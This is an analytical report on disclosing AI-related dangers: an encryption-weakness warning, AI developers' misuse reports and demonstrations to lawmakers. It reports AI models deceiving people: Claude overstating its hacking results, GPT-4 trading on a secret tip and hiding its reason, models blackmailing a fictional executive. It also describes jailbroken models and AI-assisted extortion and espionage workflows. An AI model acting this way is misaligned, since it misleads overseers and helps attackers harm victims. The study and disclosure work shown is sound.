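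In practice, the warning would have changed fewer attackers' minds than this example suggests. Intelligence agencies have always wanted to break encryption, and they had already seen from HAWK in July that AI could help. If ten capable groups were searching before the warning and two more started because of it, attempts would rise by a fifth. Under the break-even model, defenders would have to cut attackers' success rate by about 17% to compensate. Cloudflare, Google, Amazon and Microsoft handle so much internet traffic that their migrations alone could plausibly achieve this, provided they finish before an attacker succeeds.

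A rushed migration has its own risks. Birch argued in October that encryption algorithms were holding up well and that the weak point was the software around them. In January, for example, a start-up's AI had found all 12 flaws fixed in a new release of OpenSSL, a program that secures much of the internet. Organizations that rush to replace their encryption will write a lot of new code, and attackers now have AI models that are very good at finding mistakes in it. A warning that encourages careful migration by 2028 might protect people better than one that causes a panicked migration by March.

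The timing also made the advice harder to follow. On Monday the public heard that Anthropic had found a weakness in lattice-based encryption, the intended replacement. On Wednesday the government told everyone to switch to the replacement immediately. The two announcements were compatible, because the lattice result requires an enormous quantum computer and the elliptic-curve weakness reportedly does not. But the companies did not explain publicly until Saturday that the two were unrelated. A short explanation on Monday, agreed with the government in advance, would have prevented much of the confusion without revealing the elliptic-curve result.

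### Whether silence made the rumours worse

The rumours were worse than the truth in at least one respect. They said someone had broken RSA-2048, the encryption most non-specialists have heard of, but the later reports described a weakness in one version of a different scheme. The rumours unsettled cryptocurrency markets and took up the German cybersecurity agency's time.

Silence was only partly to blame for keeping the story going. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists clues that also contributed, including vague posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings. Anthropic had briefed many outside experts, and they do not seem to have agreed on what to tell people who asked. Aaronson said he had refused to lie when readers asked him directly, but his answers revealed that there was a secret. Anthropic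 should have agreed on a dull, true answer with its staff and the people it briefed.

Aaronson could not understand why Anthropic did not release the lattice paper as soon as the rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat. His criticism seems fair, because earlier publication would have added little security risk and would have replaced one frightening mystery with a technical result that experts could assess. Anthropic may have needed the time to finish checking the paper or to consult the government.

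However, releasing that paper could not have ended the rumours about encryption in use, because they were partly true. Anthropic could have denied breaking RSA, but there were only two main candidates, so denying one would have pointed to the other. It could not have denied everything without lying, and the warning of 2 December would have exposed the lie. In *Cryptopocalypse* on 1 December, Recht (2026) criticized the "irresponsible rumor mongering" and was unafraid of quantum computers, which have never factored a number larger than 15. His scepticism was a sensible response to the lattice papers, but it did not apply to a weakness that needs no quantum computer.

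A vague official warning a week or two earlier would probably have been better. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should announce that it exists, withhold the details and give the world time to migrate. The companies and the NSA eventually did something close to this, though they have not said they have a practical attack. If they had done it in mid-November, people would have heard the news first from officials who could also tell them what to do. Attackers would have learned two weeks sooner that a search was worthwhile, but that is a small loss compared with the years that migration takes.

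### Telling officials first

HAWK's designers could withdraw it by themselves, but no single team controls elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic therefore needed somebody who could check the finding, judge its urgency and coordinate the response. The NSA could do all three, and it briefed its British counterparts. Germany's agency seems to have known less, since it was publicly investigating the RSA rumour two days before the American warning, but it may have known more than it could admit.

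Telling the NSA first also had a drawback, because the agency breaks foreign codes and might have used the weakness while only it and a few companies knew about it. The NSA had a reason to keep quiet in 2026 similar to the one Britain had in 1917. Birch recalls that British intelligence decrypted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British made it look like a leak from a Mexican telegraph office, because Germany would have changed its codes if it had known the truth.

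The NSA doesn't appear to have delayed its warning, which by VandeHei's account came sooner than even the companies expected. Even so, a developer shouldn't have to rely on an agency's good intentions. Coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline, after which the finder warns the public whether or not everyone is ready. The joint statement does not mention one. Anthropic could have agreed in October, for example, to publish a basic warning after 90 days, while giving officials the right to argue for more time.

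The number of people told also seems to have affected secrecy. Anthropic shared the lattice result with many cryptographers, and outsiders were guessing its title within weeks. The elliptic-curve finding stayed out of the newspapers from October until 7 December. It may have contributed to the rumours before then, but nobody has traced them to a particular leak.

### What a pause can achieve

The strongest reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A pause would limit what could be stolen, because the companies would not be finding new weaknesses. But it would not protect the weaknesses they have already found, which they can protect only by restricting access to them.

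The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, disagreed with slowing the research. In a *Fortune* essay on 4 December, she called for careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay when they argued in their joint statement that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. The companies had an interest in saying so, but two companies had just found weaknesses separately, which is good evidence that a third could.

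Mowshowitz expects a pause at the three leading laboratories to gain between a few months and a year or two. He predicts that Chinese models will reach the necessary level about 12 months after American ones, and quotes the investor Nic Carter's estimate of six to nine months. He also notes that a thief could steal the models instead of the results and use them to look for weaknesses. While research is paused, defenders don't learn which systems will fail, which makes it harder to persuade anyone to act. Because the models keep improving, somebody who resumed the work later might break several schemes in quick succession. He would still accept a pause if the consequences of a break were bad enough, and thinks the government should decide.

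A rough calculation shows that the case for pausing research depends heavily on the chance of theft. Suppose that an adversary will find a certain weakness by itself in 12 months. If American laboratories keep working, they will find it sooner, and there is a 20% chance that the adversary will steal it, on average six months from now. A complete pause would then delay the adversary by 1.2 months on average. Continuing the research is better if it would let defenders finish protecting their systems more than 1.2 months earlier. If the chance of theft were 80%, the pause would delay the adversary by 4.8 months and be much easier to justify.

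A pause will also help some organizations far more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating by mid-2027, around the earliest that Chinese laboratories might catch up, according to Carter's and Mowshowitz's estimates. Many governments have been aiming for 2031 or later. A year's delay could therefore protect the companies that found the weaknesses while leaving most hospitals, banks and government offices exposed.

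Altman pointed out on a podcast, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that researchers have to look for attacks on encryption in order to design schemes that resist them, and that what they find may also work on older schemes. Stopping all research into attacks would therefore also slow the work of replacing those older schemes. The New York Times described a small team working closely with the NSA, which seems better than a complete halt because fewer people could leak a result and researchers could keep testing the new standards. Reuters has reported that the NSA is considering wider restrictions, including security clearances for the companies' researchers. These would make theft harder, but they would also shut out many of the academics who normally check such work.

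### What nobody outside can tell yet

The most important unknown is how serious the weakness is. "Weaker version" could mean an old variant that few people use or one found in millions of devices. Until the companies or the NSA say which, outsiders can't judge whether the two-month wait between discovery and warning was prudent or reckless.

Outsiders also don't know who else has found the weaknesses. According to the joint statement, they have always existed, so an intelligence agency could have discovered them years ago. In that case, the secrecy protected very little, and earlier disclosure would have been better for everyone except that agency.

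Defenders' response will be easier to measure than attackers'. Companies such as Cloudflare can count how many connections use post-quantum encryption, and a rise after 2 December well above the previous trend would suggest that the warning worked. The attackers' response will probably stay hidden for much longer. A criminal who breaks a common form of encryption may steal something conspicuous, but a state would hide the source of its information, as Britain did in 1917. Even if years pass without a visible attack, the warning may still have led someone to look for weaknesses.

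## Whether reports on AI misuse teach or inspire attackers

AI developers publish *threat-intelligence reports* that describe who misused their models, what the attackers wanted and how the developers stopped them. Unlike the encryption warning of December 2026, which concerned attacks that nobody was known to have carried out, these reports cover attacks that people have carried out or attempted. At least one attacker already knows each method, so a report can do harm only by teaching the method to others or making them more eager to try it.

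### What developers publish and leave out

OpenAI had been publishing reports on AI misuse for two years when it released *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February 2026. Google and Anthropic have published theirs since early 2025. Together the three companies released at least 12 between January 2025 and September 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The longest is probably Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on 10 September 2026. It covers seven kinds of misuse, from cyberattacks to biology, and is 154 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*.

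Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. This makes sense for defenders, who need to hear about new methods, but it also gives would-be attackers other people's best ideas.

AI companies usually leave the victims' names, the exact prompts and the number of people who tried something similar and failed out of their misuse reports. They often don't know how an operation ended. For example, Anthropic can watch someone use Claude to write propaganda but has to rely on outside sources to learn whether anyone read it. Google can see somewhat more, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims.

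### The 2025 extortion and espionage cases

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* begins with a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic puts the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000, but elsewhere in the case study it writes that some exceeded $500,000. It does not report whether anyone paid.

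Anthropic describes the attack in five stages. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems, helped the criminal move through victims' networks, disguised malicious software and sorted the stolen records. It then studied each victim's finances to work out how much to demand. Anthropic replaced the real prompts with simulated ones and removed the commands. But it kept many of the headings, so readers still get an outline of how the criminal organized the work. An outline like this would probably help a beginner more than an expert.

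The company gave technical indicators only to "key partners". Indicators are traces, such as internet addresses, web domains and file fingerprints, that defenders can look for in their records.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November and describes a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

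These times leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had to build the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work. Both facts would help anyone judging the threat, and might discourage an imitator who expected the AI to do everything.

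### Vivid stories with few indicators

Many security researchers disliked the November report. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators and nothing defenders could act on, and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". It also quoted a specialist known as djnn, who listed what such reports normally contain, including domains, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and recommendations. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had included indicators in a report on another suspected China-linked group that it believed was using AI.

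Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. This partly answers the complaint, because some defenders did get what they needed. But it weakens the case for publishing the rest, because organizations with an agreement could get the indicators without a public report, and a small hospital without one got only a report that left them out.

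The break-even model shows why this mix is bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vivid report increases attempts by 10% and that its description of the workflow makes each attempt 5% more likely to succeed. Defenders must then cut attackers' success by about 13% to compensate. If the story alone leads them to cut it by 5%, expected harm rises by about 10%. If the report also includes indicators and advice that raise the cut to 20%, expected harm falls by about 8%.

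Some critics wanted details that would also have helped attackers. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for prompts, code samples, failures and "friction points". An attacker could copy a working prompt. An account of where the attacks failed would mostly help defenders judge how worried to be, though it might also show a skilled attacker which problem to solve next.

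### The 2026 reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that they had used an AI model, though probably not its own, to help find the flaw and write the exploit. It told the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack. Google did not name the tool, but it named several kinds of malware and some freely available hacking programs, and it classified the attackers' techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue.

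Anthropic's September report came closer to what the critics had wanted. Several of its cyber cases include internet addresses, domains or Telegram accounts linked to the attackers. In one case, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations, many of them connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14. In another, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that every attempt to reach the model failed.

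OpenAI's reports tend to be less dramatic. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. OpenAI described some of the resulting malware as having "low-to-mid maturity", as quoted in The Stack.

| Report | Attackers' aims | Account of the workflow | Public indicators | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025, extortion case | Money | Five stages, with simulated prompts | None | 17 or more organizations possibly affected, payments unknown |
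| OpenAI, October 2025 | Fraud, hacking and propaganda | AI added to existing methods | Categories of technique | Mostly attempts to work faster and make fewer errors |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Espionage | Six stages, with times for people and AI | None | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Crime, espionage and propaganda | Named tools and malware | Categories of technique | One new exploit, possibly stopped before use |
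| Anthropic, September 2026, cyber cases | Crime, espionage and politics | Detailed, with diagrams | Addresses, domains and accounts | From complete failure to thefts of millions of records |

Indicators also go out of date faster than they used to. A Russian espionage group in the September report had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they couldn't. A file fingerprint published months later would not stop such a group, though it could still help a victim discover an old break-in. The critics were right about the November report, but a list of addresses would have been only a partial remedy. Advice based on attackers' behaviour, such as watching for one account that makes several requests a second, should stay useful longer.

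### Whether attackers copied the reports

Anthropic predicted in November 2025 that the espionage group's techniques would spread. Ten months later it wrote that this way of working had "proliferated across every class of actors" it had investigated. Attackers may have learned from the November report, but there are other good explanations. Anyone could download free programs such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same structure, and the models had improved. The idea also predated the report, as researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025 that used ChatGPT to automate much of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop.

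No published study isolates the effect of reports on AI misuse on attackers, and there seems to be no documented case of an attacker citing or copying one. The best evidence comes from studies of what criminals discuss online.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined 97,895 forum threads that mentioned AI-related terms between November 2022 and December 2025, and later extended the collection to 175,290 threads, up to July 2026. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read several thousand themselves. Forum members were clearly interested in news about AI crime, and most of what they wrote about deceiving people with cloned voices and faked video was discussion of press reports. But the study found little sign that this interest led to new techniques. For example, it found no community devoted to working out how to make AI write malware.

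Their counts also give a rough test of the effect of Anthropic's August 2025 report, which described in detail what a criminal had done with Claude Code. If many forum members had turned to Claude because of the report, mentions of the model should have jumped that autumn. Instead they grew steadily, then rose rapidly in early 2026, when ordinary programmers were also adopting new versions of Claude. This is evidence against a large and immediate effect on these forums, but it doesn't rule out a smaller or slower one. A few skilled readers could also have learned a lot without posting anything.

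*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on the dark web forum Dread, using almost 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from 2018 to January 2026. Talk of AI was common in communities where people share knowledge, but almost absent where they discuss carrying out fraud. People may have been reading and talking about AI more than using it, or those who used it may have had no reason to say so. About 4,500 accounts, or 8.8% of users, wrote nearly half of the content and connected different parts of the fraud business. A report that reached only a few of them could therefore spread widely on the forum.

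The forum studies and the developers' reports give very different impressions. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Hughes and colleagues found beginners complaining, as late as mid-2026, that they could not get anything useful out of AI without expertise. Both could be right, because Anthropic selected its most striking cases, while the forum researchers studied small-time criminals and excluded states and organized crime. The people Anthropic describes matter more for attention hazard, and they are the least likely to discuss their reading on a forum.

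Researchers could run a better test using the tools named in the reports. Google named the free hacking programs Hexstrike and Strix in May 2026, and Anthropic named PentAGI in September. Researchers could compare downloads of these programs before and after those dates with downloads of similar programs not mentioned in any report. Many of the new users would be curious security professionals, so researchers would also need to check whether the programs appeared more often in real attacks.

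### WormGPT

The clearest example of publicity affecting a criminal AI product involves news coverage rather than a developer's report. WormGPT was a chatbot sold to criminals as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. *Malla* (2024), a study of such services, lists it from July 2023 at €109 a month. A security company described it that month, and news sites around the world repeated the story, alerting potential customers to the product and its supposed danger. Forum members were soon asking for free access to WormGPT and similar tools.

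Competitors appeared almost at once. *Malla* lists FraudGPT and WolfGPT from the same month, and Evil-GPT and BadGPT from August. Some sellers may have copied WormGPT after seeing the coverage, but ChatGPT was already famous and an unrestricted version was an obvious idea.

WormGPT closed that August, weeks after the coverage began. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a closing message from the sellers of a "much-reported" criminal chatbot, who complained that the media's portrayal was harming them. The sellers also admitted that the product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known trick. The chatbot was probably WormGPT, because the sellers mention GPT-J, the free model on which WormGPT was reportedly based. However, the paper hides the chatbot's name and dates the message to the second quarter of 2024, which doesn't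 match when WormGPT closed.

Publicity seems to have helped the sellers find customers and then made the business too conspicuous to continue. WormGPT was a minor subject in the forum data, with fewer than 25 threads at any time. Interest in using chatbots for crime continued, but after early 2024 members talked less about special criminal chatbots and more about getting round the safeguards of ordinary ones. Like the exaggerated alarm about anthrax, the coverage at least pointed people towards something that barely worked. Developers' reports are more dangerous in this respect because they describe methods that attackers have used successfully.

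### What the reports achieve

The best-documented benefit of public reports on AI misuse is that they help other people find the same attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes groups apparently based in China that seemed to have used both OpenAI's models and another American laboratory's. If only one company bans such a group, it can continue with another company's models. Anthropic found many accounts belonging to fraudulent North Korean IT workers through public reporting on the scheme, then found more through private exchanges. In 2026 it removed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had investigated the radio station involved. Small research groups like this one are often outside the companies' sharing agreements, so public reports may be the only ones they see.

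Attackers also learn from reports that AI companies are watching for misuse. Some may give up, but others will hide better. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the activity look like theirs. Attackers have a reason to do this even without published reports, since companies ban the accounts they catch. But a report can make hiding easier by revealing how the company caught someone. Anthropic wrote in its November report that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and the next group could infer that it should work in shorter bursts.

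A few attackers may want the attention. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that the Chinese group had probably wanted Anthropic to notice it, because it could have used a private model instead. She thought it might have been sending a message to Washington. If so, Anthropic's report helped deliver that message. But this is speculation, and a simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work.

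Policymakers find a real case harder to dismiss than a forecast. US senator Chris Murphy responded publicly to the November report within days. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Meta released open models and had an interest in avoiding regulation, while Anthropic had an interest in appearing vigilant. Outsiders could not settle the argument because they could not check the evidence. In September 2026, a user on X quoted by The National (2026) similarly objected that the press was repeating Anthropic's unverifiable claims.

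Aggregate figures can inform policymakers without giving attackers a story to imitate. In 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned over the previous year for hacking-related misuse. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures cover only people Anthropic caught, so they can't show how common misuse is, but a legislator can learn more about ordinary cases from them than from one spectacular attack.

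The benefits seem large enough to justify publishing in most cases. Companies could get most of those benefits from reports that give less detail about how attacks work and more help to defenders outside the private sharing agreements.

### Choices for a report's author

A company that discovers an attack should send indicators to victims and other platforms immediately, since attackers may replace their tools within days. The public story can wait until the company has blocked the method and warned the victims, and it should also wait for a fix if the attack depends on an unfixed flaw. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its report two months later, which was late for anyone searching for the attackers but soon enough for legislators.

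When describing the attackers' workflow, the author should ask what a defender would do with each detail. Security staff can use the order of the stages, the speed of the requests and the signs that someone has broken into a network. They rarely need to know how the attackers got the model to comply or divided the work to avoid suspicion. Other AI developers do need this information, and the author can share it with them privately. The attackers' failures are worth publishing if they show that the method was harder than it looks, but not if they show other attackers what to fix.

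Naming a tool helps defenders recognize it but also advertises it. If attackers already use it widely, as they apparently did with PentAGI by September 2026, naming it probably does little harm. Naming an obscure free program that one group has used successfully is riskier, so the author could instead describe the traces it leaves. Reports should publicize a paid criminal service as little as possible, including its brand name and price. Anthropic's dull labels for attackers, such as GTG-1002, are useful because an attacker who wants fame gains little from them.

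Claims of success need the most care because journalists repeat them. Anthropic wrote that the espionage group had targeted roughly 30 organizations and breached a handful, but CyberScoop opened its article by saying that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 were breached. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner wrote that researchers had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons", while an Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO referred to research that could have led to such weapons. The author can make these errors less likely by putting the number of confirmed breaches in the first sentence, before the number of targets, and stating what the attackers failed to do. Calling an attack the first of its kind is also risky because ambitious attackers may try to outdo it.

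## Showing lawmakers and the public a dangerous capability

The misuse reports describe attacks that people attempted. Someone who wants officials to act before an attack happens has to describe a hypothetical attack or stage a demonstration, and many choose a demonstration because descriptions often fail. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers three psychological reasons why descriptions fail. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. People also judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a vivid example can make a risk seem more probable.

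Some researchers design experiments with lawmakers and the public in mind. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose of the company's best-known experiment, in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive, was to have something to describe to policymakers. The team wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

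An image that legislators remember can also stay with attackers. Using a harmless prop removes the data hazard from a demonstration, but not this attention hazard. William Cohen's televised bag of sugar didn't teach anyone how to make anthrax, but it may have helped draw al-Qaeda's attention to it.

### Four early demonstrations

In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute showed a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in Geneva, where government experts were discussing autonomous weapons. In the film, a chief executive presents tiny drones that recognize faces and kill with an explosive charge, and unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and students. Russell told Crowder (2017) that he had written a one-page outline and that the production company came up with the sales presentation. According to Common Dreams (2017), the organizers of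 the screening hoped it would increase pressure on the experts.

The film contained no working method, and its makers wanted as many viewers as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) claims the film had more than 70 million views. The film did not bring about a ban, and the institute released the sequel four years later, before another UN meeting, which also ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. There seems to be no documented case of an attacker copying the film, and Islamic State was already dropping small bombs from hobby drones before the film appeared. But a group that got the idea of selecting victims by their faces from the film would have had no reason to say so.

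Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, chose a much smaller audience. In 2023 he brought a box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube to a briefing for White House officials. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had given him the recipe. The tubes showed that the ingredients were obtainable, which a printout of the chatbot's answer could not have shown. They did not show that a beginner could assemble the ingredients, since Casagrande was an expert.

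That October President Biden signed an executive order that called for screening of synthetic DNA orders and for tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. The order is weak evidence that the briefing worked, because it covered many subjects and officials had many advisers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The public read about the box of test tubes more than a year after the briefing, in the opening lines of the Bloomberg article.

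At a closed Senate forum in September 2023, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that his engineers had got Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable model, to give a detailed walkthrough for making anthrax as a weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find such instructions online. *Mark Zuckerberg confronted about Meta's Llama 2 AI* reprints a news report from the following week, based on the accounts of two senators and another person familiar with the forum.

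Neither man's claim establishes how dangerous the model was, which would require comparing how far people get with the model to how far they get with a search engine alone. Harris's claim was unusually hazardous once it leaked, because it named a model that anyone could run at home, where Meta could not monitor or withdraw it. The claim had no visible effect on policy, and Meta released Llama 3 for download the following spring.

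Apollo Research, a London organization led by Marius Hobbhahn, gave a much safer demonstration at the British government's AI summit that November. It put GPT-4 in charge of trading for an invented company, with no real shares involved. Simulated colleagues said that the company was struggling, and one passed on a tip about a secret merger. GPT-4 had been told that trading on such a tip was forbidden, but it did so anyway and then hid the reason from its manager.

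A demonstration in which a model misbehaves without being asked is generally less useful to attackers than one in which it helps a wrongdoer. Insider traders, for example, gain almost nothing from Apollo's demonstration that an AI might lie to its manager. The demonstration probably didn't cause the summit's main results, though. Britain had announced its AI Safety Institute the week before, and diplomats had negotiated the summit's joint declaration in advance.

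### Demonstrations for Congress in 2025 and 2026

CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, has given more than 100 briefings built around interactive demonstrations. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes an early demonstration that showed legislative staff in California how AI could help with fraud and disinformation. CivAI later demonstrated an app that got popular AI models to produce what looked like full instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. By early 2026 it had shown the app privately about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices, security officials and congressional committees, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*.

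The app was persuasive partly because it contradicted what officials had heard. Senior staff at one congressional office told CivAI that, two weeks earlier, an AI company's lobbyists had assured them guardrails prevented such answers. It is less clear how dangerous the answers were. CivAI's outside experts judged them "by and large correct", but Google said it couldn't verify this. One of the two models TIME saw had fallen below Anthropic's threshold for danger in trials of how much it helped novices. Both models were older, and their makers had since strengthened the safeguards on newer ones.

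Gross (2025) reports in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* that CivAI keeps the app private to avoid inspiring anyone. But CivAI also showed it to Gross and to TIME's reporter, and their articles named the models and the pathogens but left out nearly all the instructions. CivAI estimates that AI has raised the number of people able to recreate a virus like polio from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000 in 2025, and that the number could reach 1.5 million in 2028. If this is even roughly right, publicity will become more dangerous over time, because more of the people it attracts will be able to act.

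In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to a closed demonstration by a government-backed research centre on terrorism. Members could question AI models whose safeguards had been removed, though the organizers concealed the models' names. The centre had also asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, while the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. The comparison was useful because it showed what the safeguards were preventing.

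The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, told reporters that he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The centre gave reporters its research, and the committee reprinted Politico's article on its website as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). Readers therefore learned the technical name for such models, a possible target, and one congressman's view that most of the tools were easy to obtain. After that, hiding the models' names achieved little because anyone could search for the technical name.

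Two months later Anthropic gave lawmakers a closed demonstration of Mythos. The company told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. The model did so, then fixed the flaw. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), which draws on Punchbowl News, does not specify whether the bank was simulated. Garbarino came out shaken and said, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is". He also backed a proposed federal framework for AI, though he may have supported it before the demonstration.

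A real incident seems to have had a more direct effect than the staged demonstrations, none of which is as clearly linked to a bill. In July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Senator Bernie Sanders then arranged a private bipartisan briefing for September. The speakers were to include Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the incident, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. But Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December that none of the three major federal proposals on frontier AI had become law.

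### How to find out what a demonstration did

CivAI could test its effect on policy by briefing offices in random order. Suppose it divided 24 offices into two equal groups, briefed one group first, and found that six of those 12 offices supported a bill, compared with three of the 12 still waiting. If the briefings had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 40% of the time, so several organizations would have to pool their briefings to get a clear answer.

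Nobody appears to have published data on whether any of these demonstrations attracted attackers. For the April event, researchers could track downloads of models without safeguards and use ordinary free models as the control group. They could track downloads of the hacking tools named in misuse reports in a similar way.

A demonstrator can also make the audience's interest easier to trace by using an invented bank or chemical with a distinctive name. AI developers can later look for requests that mention it. Most people making those requests would also be harmless, but developers would at least know that the demonstration had reached them. The demonstrator should tell the audience that the name is invented.

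### Experiments on persuasion

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the largest experiment on lawmakers. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, sending each one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face-recognition error. Legislators who received stories were 30% more likely to click on a link, or register for or attend a webinar, than those who received only basic information about the think tank. Neutral facts with a fact sheet worked just as well. The experiment cannot show whether anyone changed a vote, but it suggests that a sober briefing can get a legislator's attention without spectacle.

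Vivid stories have a clearer advantage with the public. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story raised concern about AI, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did. A statistical analysis attributed the difference to participants finding the stories about individuals more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only one about a hypothetical future event, was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, the danger in the 2022 paper on toxic molecules.

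Videos may be more persuasive than articles. *Paper Summary* reports ten surveys of 50 people each, in which participants estimated, before and after seeing a news item or video, the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The surveys had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they guessed what the researchers were looking for.

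*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found smaller effects in three experiments that had a comparison group and a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Seeing headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. People remained more concerned about immediate harms whichever headlines they saw.

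Two further studies give reason to expect modest effects from warnings about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts readings on safety and found no clear change in their opinions. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, described in Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. Reminding people of science fiction beforehand affected only those who had watched a lot of it. These results count against the idea that alarming imagery automatically changes minds, though the experiment did not test *Slaughterbots* itself.

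When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups, recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then describing the Hugging Face break-in, and only then discussing future catastrophes. A public campaign can therefore leave out pathogens and nerve agents without losing much, and may even gain support. Deciding whether to mention them is harder when the audience is the officials responsible for those dangers.

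### Designs that give less away

| Design | What persuades the audience | What may still spread | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed room | A live display and a chance to ask questions | Everything, if someone talks | Outsiders cannot check it |
| Harmless stand-in task | A live display | The idea that a dangerous version would work | The audience may doubt that the two are equally hard |
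| Blurred output | The sight of a real answer | The subject and perhaps the model | The audience cannot judge the answer |
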